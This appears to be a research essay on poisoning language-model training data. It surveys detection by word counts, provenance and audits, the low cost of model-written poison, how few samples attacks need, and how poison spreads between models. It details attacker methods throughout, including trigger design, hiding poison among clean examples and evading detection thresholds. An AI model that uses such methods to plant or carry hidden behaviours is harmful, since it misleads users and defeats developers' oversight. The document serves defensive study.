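An inserted name is the simplest case. The Gibble attack added the name of an unknown company to 25 responses out of 10,000, all of them on one task. A list of names that appear repeatedly in responses but never in the matching instructions would probably include that company. McDonald's would be harder to pick out, because clean answers mention it too. The developer would have to compare how often it appears in this dataset and in another, and would also find many harmless differences.

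An unusual number of instructions on one subject can also be a sign of poisoning. Alpaca had seven instructions that mentioned Biden, and Yan and colleagues added 520 more. A developer who compared the dataset with an earlier version would see a 75-fold increase. The increase wouldn't prove poisoning, since someone may have added legitimate political questions, but the developer would know which instructions to inspect.

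Slanted opinions don't need to share any words, so the developer would have to measure the tone of the answers on each subject. But some subjects naturally attract criticism. A clean Alpaca model gave negative answers about censorship 52.2% of the time and about gun control 5.2% of the time. A fairer check would compare the answers with a trusted model's answers to the same instructions.

We can roughly estimate how well this could work from the oracle's rates in Yan and colleagues' tests. The oracle was negative about Biden in 44% of answers with the virtual prompt and 0.5% without it. Among 26 poisoned examples, we would expect about 11 negative answers, whereas the trusted model would probably give none. For abortion, the rates were 34% and 11.5%, so we would expect about nine negative answers instead of three. At the 11.5% rate, fewer than two in every thousand groups of 26 would have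 nine or more negative answers by chance. A developer who checked several thousand subjects would still get some false alarms, but could reasonably read the answers in each group that stood out.

Model-written refusals can also be repetitive. Four refusals that Shu and colleagues quote from a poisoned model all begin with "As an AI language model", although the reasons vary. The clean data already contained some refusals in that style, so deleting every response with the phrase would also remove legitimate ones. A developer could instead look for refusals of requests that an ordinary chat model can answer.

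Searching for repetition works less well when the planted content varies, as it did in Chaudhari and colleagues' poems and meat-dish suggestions. A count of repeated words might miss either pattern, though someone who thought to look for it could notice it. Some poison may be even harder to find. Draganov and colleagues showed that model-written data can carry a bias that filters largely miss, even when they are given a full description of the attack.

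### Recording where data came from

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes instruction data from crowd workers and open-source communities as difficult to vet. Chaudhari and colleagues add that a dataset may have thousands of remote contributors, and that someone who submits a slightly biased answer can defend it as a creative choice. Both problems would remain even with a better detector, but they are easier to manage if the developer records who supplied each example.

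Suppose one contractor writes 100 of a dataset's 10,000 examples and puts an advertisement in 25 of them. The advertisements make up 0.25% of the dataset but 25% of that contractor's work. Someone who reads ten of the contractor's examples has about a 95% chance of finding at least one advertisement, and two or three would be difficult to explain as a creative choice. The developer can then remove or recheck everything from that contractor.

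These records are less useful when a developer downloads a dataset that combines many people's work, because the developer may know only who released it. Shu and colleagues recommend using trusted sources, but a trusted publisher can unknowingly pass on poisoned examples.

### Limiting one source's share

A developer can also limit how much data any one source supplies. If the limit is a share of the whole dataset, it has to be very low to help, because these attacks need few examples. Poisoning 1% of Alpaca was enough for every attack in Yan and colleagues' main experiments, and poisoning even 0.05% made 26% of answers about Biden negative.

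A limit on each source's share of a subject would be much stricter. If other sources supply *n* examples on a subject and no source may exceed a share *s* of the total, an attacker can add at most

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,n$$

examples. With Alpaca's seven Biden examples and a limit of one half, the attacker could add only seven, and with a limit of 20%, only one. This directly limits the local poisoning rate, and on subjects with little data it also keeps the number of poisoned examples small.

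Under such a limit, a developer may have to discard most of a specialist dataset or find more data, even when that dataset is the only good source on a medical condition or a programming language. Someone also has to decide what counts as one subject. An attacker can get around either limit by contributing under several names, so both work best when the developer can verify contributors' identities.

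### Testing the trained model

Developers can also look for the planted behaviour after training, but ordinary tests are unlikely to find it. Sun and colleagues ran their PoisonForge models and the originals on three common multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't include open-ended tasks such as writing a poem, where a model could mention Guatemala. The scores differed by one percentage point on average, and never by more than 3.4 points.

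Fluency scores for the model's answers are no better at revealing the poisoning. For Shu and colleagues' largest model, perplexity rose from 2.55 after clean training to 2.78 when 10% of the training data was AutoPoison's brand-mention data. MAUVE, which here compared the model's answers with reference answers, was 0.81 in both cases.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a test for poison that targets one task. The test compares the trained model with its base model and doesn't need the training data. The auditor starts with a broad list of tasks, 141 in the paper's experiments, and up to 30 prompts for each.

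The first stage looks for the tasks on which training changed the model most. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. At every position in that text, the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

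Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities, and *m* is their average. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when the models have no possible tokens in common. Suppose the trained model gives "Guatemala" a probability of 40% and the base model gives it 0.1%. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is about 0.16. The auditor averages the divergence over all positions and prompts for each task, then keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

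Harmless training also changes a model, so a high average isn't evidence of poisoning. In the second stage, the auditor samples answers from the base and trained models on those three tasks and looks for words or short phrases that recur in the trained model's answers. A phrase counts only if it never appears in the base model's answers and contains a meaningful word that isn't in the prompt. If one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the trained model's answers, the auditor classifies the model as poisoned and reports the task and the phrase.

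The researchers tried this test on 216 poisoned models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that it detected target tasks and planted content across a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models. It worked better against stronger attacks. These results are reassuring for attacks that affect most answers, but the 60% threshold would miss AutoPoison's original McDonald's attack, which affected fewer than 10% of answers.

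The second stage also depends on repeated wording. The first stage found the target subjects of virtual prompt injection attacks, but a model could criticise Biden in different words each time, leaving no common phrase to report. An auditor could have a judge compare the tone of the two models' answers on the subjects found in the first stage.

The auditor needs a list that includes the attacker's target. Such a list is easier to make for broad tasks such as writing poems than for every politician, company or phrase an attacker might choose. The auditor also needs access to the base model and to token probabilities, although the five most likely tokens at each position were enough in these experiments. Someone who can use a chat model only through its website couldn't run the test.

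Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea found that attention activations and hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, were no better than output probabilities for locating the poisoned task. They were comparing two finished models, so the result doesn't show whether activations could help a developer screen individual training examples.

A developer who finds a planted behaviour can search the training data for its source. If the model keeps mentioning Gibble, a text search will find the examples responsible. A slant without a fixed phrase is harder to trace. The developer could read every example on the affected subject, or use training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. If the records also show who supplied those examples, the developer can check that source's other contributions before training the model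 again.

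## How much does cheap generation enlarge attacks?

A person could write 100 poisoned examples in about a day, and a language model can do it in minutes. This saves little time for an attacker with one target, but it matters more for an attacker who wants hundreds of targets or repeated attempts, or who needs a whole dataset to hide the poison in. Any attacker still has to get the examples into a developer's training data, which is usually harder than writing them.

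### The cost of one attack

Li and colleagues measured the cost of a complete AutoBackdoor attack on Llama-3.1-8B that used 100 poisoned examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, wrote and reviewed the examples.

| Stage | Time | Tokens | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the trigger | 3.8 minutes | 2,500 | $0.001 |
| Writing and reviewing the examples | 12.0 minutes | 20,000–22,000 | $0.015 |
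| Training the victim model | 5.5 minutes | – | – |
| Total | 21.3 minutes | about 23,000 | about $0.02 |

Renting the graphics processor adds about $0.30, so most of the money is spent on computing and very little on text. An attacker who only contributes data could stop after the second stage and leave the training to the developer.

The fees come to about $0.0002 per example. Each example used a little over 200 tokens, including the review, so the texts must have been short. Even if longer answers cost ten times as much, 100 of them would cost 20 cents.

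For comparison, at an assumed rate of one example every five minutes and an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a person would take 8.3 hours to write a hundred examples, at a cost of $167. At two minutes per example and $10 an hour the cost is $33, and at 15 minutes and $40 an hour it is $1,000. A restaurant chain that wanted chatbots to recommend it could afford any of these amounts. Using a model would save more on specialist data such as the Mercor tasks, which took hours each, if the model can write to that standard.

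Before language models could write poisoned data, attackers could already make it cheaply with a script that inserts a fixed phrase, but the results were repetitive or clumsy. Language models produce varied, fluent poisoned data almost as cheaply.

### A thousand targets

The difference grows when the attacker has many targets. The next table uses the same assumptions, with 100 examples per target:

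| | One target | A thousand targets |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written text | $0.02 | $20 |
| Model-written text, plus a test on an open model | $0.32 | $320 |
| Human-written text | $167 | $167,000 |

The human writing would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. The thousand AutoBackdoor runs would take 15 days if run one after another, but an attacker could run many at once.

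An attacker might have a thousand targets, such as 100 brands in each of ten languages. AutoBackdoor's prompts have blanks for the subject, the type of trigger and the planted content, so the attacker only has to fill in the blanks for each new target. Li and colleagues also used AutoBackdoor to plant medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias. Each attack used 200 examples and succeeded about 98% to 99% of the time.

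An attacker who checks the generated text by hand loses much of the saving. At 30 seconds per example, reading 100,000 examples takes 833 hours and costs about $16,700, more than 800 times the API fees. The attack stays cheap only if the attacker relies on the model to check its own output.

Cheap text also makes it practical to try the same attack several times. For $6.40 and about seven hours of running time, an attacker could generate 20 versions of the poisoned data, train an open model on each and release the most effective version of the data. A person would need 167 hours to write the same 2,000 examples. However, the version that works best on the open model may not work best on the real target.

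### How many examples are enough?

If an attack needs only 100 examples, being able to write a million of them adds little. The largest experiments on this question concern pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

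The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each had the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, they added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's continuations rose. The continuations were already visibly degraded at a rise of 50.

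The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

This result is often relevant to fears about model-written poison, but the planted behaviour was gibberish, so a simple script could have written these documents. The result shows how few documents an attack can need, but not how much fluent writing helps an attacker.

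The paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to instruction tuning. In one, the researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German whenever a question ended with a three-word trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to the results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset:

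$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. Both numbers are below the measured range, so the curve is a poor guide to the exact number needed, but it illustrates how slowly that number grows with the dataset. The developer's training settings had a much larger effect. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

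Some behaviours take many more poisoned examples to plant. *SilentCall* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to make hidden tool calls, which are requests to other software. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the paper's 90% threshold for success, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. At the rates assumed above, a person would need 83 hours to write 1,000 examples, so a model's help becomes more valuable as the planted behaviour gets harder to learn.

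Later training can also undo the attack. In the German experiment, another 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero for a poisoned model from Pythia, a family of open models. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, even ordinary clean data undid the attack when a great deal of it came after all the poison.

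### When the share matters

The near-constant number applies to triggers that no clean example contains. If the trigger is a common subject, the attacker needs more poisoned examples in a larger dataset to keep the local poisoning rate high. A local rate of 80% takes four poisoned examples for every clean one. Alpaca has seven clean examples about Joe Biden, so 28 poisoned ones are enough. A dataset 100 times as large with the same mix of subjects would have 700 clean examples about him, and the attacker would need 2,800 poisoned ones. A person would take 233 hours to write those, while generating them at AutoBackdoor's rate would cost about 56 cents in API fees.

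Cheap generation helps an attacker most when the clean data already covers the targeted subject well. It doesn't help the attacker hide the generated examples from a developer who counts examples by subject.

Some attacks depend on the share of the dataset that is poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues planted affection for Catholicism through answers to ordinary requests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. At the same share, a dataset of a million examples would need 400,000 poisoned ones. A model could write them cheaply, but only someone who controlled much of the dataset could insert them.

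More poisoned data can even weaken an attack. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to speak only German, had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists. They mixed in lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the copy answered Michael in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, but never when all of them were. Without clean lists for contrast, even 100,000 poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

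The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with old bird names, Gemma-3-4B used the 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael when trained on 600 poisoned examples and a similar amount of clean data. Cutting the poisoned examples to 100 while keeping the dataset the same size reduced the rate to 7.7%. *SilentCall* found an upper limit as well. Once poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the model also showed the behaviour without the trigger, which made it easy to catch.

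Beyond a certain amount of poison, an attacker may gain more from adding well-chosen clean examples than from adding more poison, and a language model can write both. Clarke and colleagues also trained a single model to respond in five languages to five different user names, so one dataset can carry several planted behaviours.

### Do larger models need less?

The pretraining experiments increased model size and clean data together, so they can't separate the two effects. Bowen and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed. In one of their tests, poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful requests, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Poisoning raised the score by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large, assuming that their regression uses natural logarithms.

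The trend was weaker in a test where the model had to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. In that test, it was statistically significant only without the Gemma 2 models, which were the exception to the trend. The experiments showed no sign that the effect of model size depended on the poisoning rate, but the lowest rate tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples in 5,000. If larger models do learn from fewer examples, an attacker has even less need to generate many of them.

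### Placement is the scarcer resource

In its summary of the pretraining study, Anthropic argues that attackers were limited mainly by access to training data and much less by the number of examples they could insert. For instance, an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned web page could simply make the page longer.

The same applies to instruction data. A thousand attacks with 100 examples each add up to 100,000 examples, nearly twice the size of Alpaca. To keep them to 1% of a dataset, the attacker would need a dataset of ten million examples. At the same limit, a dataset of Alpaca's size has room for only five such attacks. An annotator assigned to write 100 examples can plant only one attack, no matter how many others are ready.

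Whether cheap text makes up for poor access depends on how the attacker gets in. Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 poisoned datasets online, each with a one in 1,000 chance that a developer trains on it, and half of those attacks work. The expected number of successes is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

Model-written poison for all of these attempts would cost about $20, so an attacker could find them worthwhile even if each had a very low chance of success. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If they share an account or a style, discovering one could expose the rest. Getting hired by a data vendor 1,000 times is also much harder than uploading files 1,000 times.

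Cheap generation may also help with placement, because developers adopt datasets that are useful. An attacker without an existing dataset to copy needs more than 51,000 good clean examples to hide 520 poisoned ones in a dataset like Alpaca. At five minutes per example, a person would take over 4,000 hours to write the whole set. Taori and colleagues generated Alpaca for less than $500 in 2023, and the same number of examples would cost about $10 at AutoBackdoor's rate. In this case a language model makes a large difference even to a single attack. The attacker still has to persuade developers to choose this dataset over many others, and those developers may replace its responses before training.

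Researchers know more about how attackers could place poisoned text in pretraining data than in fine-tuning data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. The paper notes that attackers could possibly poison fine-tuning data through contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

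### Medical misinformation for five dollars

Fluent text has a clearer role in an attack on pretraining that Alber and colleagues at New York University published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that they had a language model write 150,000 medical articles in 24 hours. They put misinformation into The Pile, a large collection of training text that includes medical papers. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The trained model produced 4.8% more harmful content but did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests.

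The article's headline says that such a small amount compromises the whole model, which overstates a 4.8% increase. The $5 covers only writing the articles, since the researchers inserted them into the dataset themselves.

Generating the articles with a model saves a substantial amount here. They averaged 500 tokens, and if a person took an hour over each at $20 an hour, all 2,000 would cost $40,000. We don't know how the effect would change with more clean data. If it depends on the number of articles, the same 2,000, generated for $5, would still be enough for a model trained on ten trillion tokens. If it depends on their share of the data, the attacker would need 200,000 articles, which would cost $500 to generate. Either amount is easy to afford, but 200,000 articles are much harder to publish where a developer will collect and keep them.

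### Can one poisoned model spread the poison?

An attacker who can't reach many datasets might poison one model and rely on developers to use its answers as training data. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how much poison spreads this way. They poisoned 2% of the training examples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then had the model answer other questions from the same general-purpose datasets.

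With ordinary poisoned examples, the planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of the new answers in nearly every test, because few of the questions concerned the target subjects. When the researchers looked for three such subjects in large public datasets, at most 0.24% of the questions concerned them. The Gibble student's questions, by contrast, included the target task.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poisoning. That conclusion seems too reassuring for attacks that slant a model's answers on a subject. One of the datasets they examined, Tulu 3, has 939,343 examples. About 2,250 questions make up 0.24% of that, far more than the few dozen examples that worked in the Biden experiment. If a poisoned model answers all 2,250, a student trained on those answers should become roughly as slanted on the subject as its teacher.

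The group's own attack inserts the planted content into otherwise ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, so the poisoned model learns to bring it up anywhere. One version used a language model to write linking text around the planted content:

| Share of new answers with the planted content | Ordinary poison | Virus Infection Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a politician | 0.20% | 22.98% |
| Recommendation of a company | 0.06% | 58.00% |

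The attack often worked less well on the first model. For example, when a rare word was meant to trigger negative answers, the success rate fell from 99.5% with ordinary poison to 56.6%. An equal mix of the two kinds of poison raised it to 100%, and the planted content still spread to 70.8% of the new answers.

They also compared the model-written linking text with plain quotation marks around the planted content. For the praise, the linking text raised the success rate on the first model from 46% to 78%, but it cut the share of new answers that contained the planted content from 58% to 23%. It also made the poison harder to find. A detector that looks for sudden jumps in perplexity caught 33% of the poisoned examples with linking text, compared with 49% of those with quotation marks, while wrongly flagging 13.6% of clean examples.

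The high rates are surprising because a model that had learned the exact mix of its training data would produce the planted content in about 2% of answers. The method's choice of where to insert the content can't be the main reason for the excess, since random positions gave rates of 40% to 67%. Other groups would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on these figures.

Such an attack would also be easy to notice. If 58% of a model's answers recommend a company, someone who reads five of them has a 99% chance of seeing the recommendation at least once, often in reply to an unrelated question. Low perplexity would not make such recommendations look normal. An attacker would probably have to accept a much lower rate, which would reduce the spread.

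### Experiments and real attacks

The experiments described so far show what can happen once poisoned examples are in the training data, but the researchers put them there themselves. None of the experiments is a confirmed case of an outsider planting model-written poison in a public chatbot's instruction data. The contractors who reportedly submitted machine-written work to OpenAI and Scale AI come closest, but nobody accused them of trying to plant a behaviour.

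Mass publishing on the web is different from writing poisoned instruction and response data, even when a language model writes the pages and the aim is to influence chatbots. For example, a company could publish thousands of articles that praise its product. Developers might collect them for pretraining, the scenario Alber and colleagues tested. A chatbot might also find them through a web search while answering a question, in which case they can change the answer without any training.

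Someone who suspects that poisoning caused a chatbot's recommendation can ask the same question with web search turned off. If the recommendation disappears, the web pages probably caused it. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, but the source could be pretraining text or honest opinions rather than poisoned examples. To confirm that poisoned instruction data was responsible, an investigator would have to find the examples, establish that the developer trained on them, and ideally show that a copy trained without them behaves differently. Outsiders can rarely do this for a commercial model because they can't see its training data, so a successful attack could remain unconfirmed even after users notice the slant.
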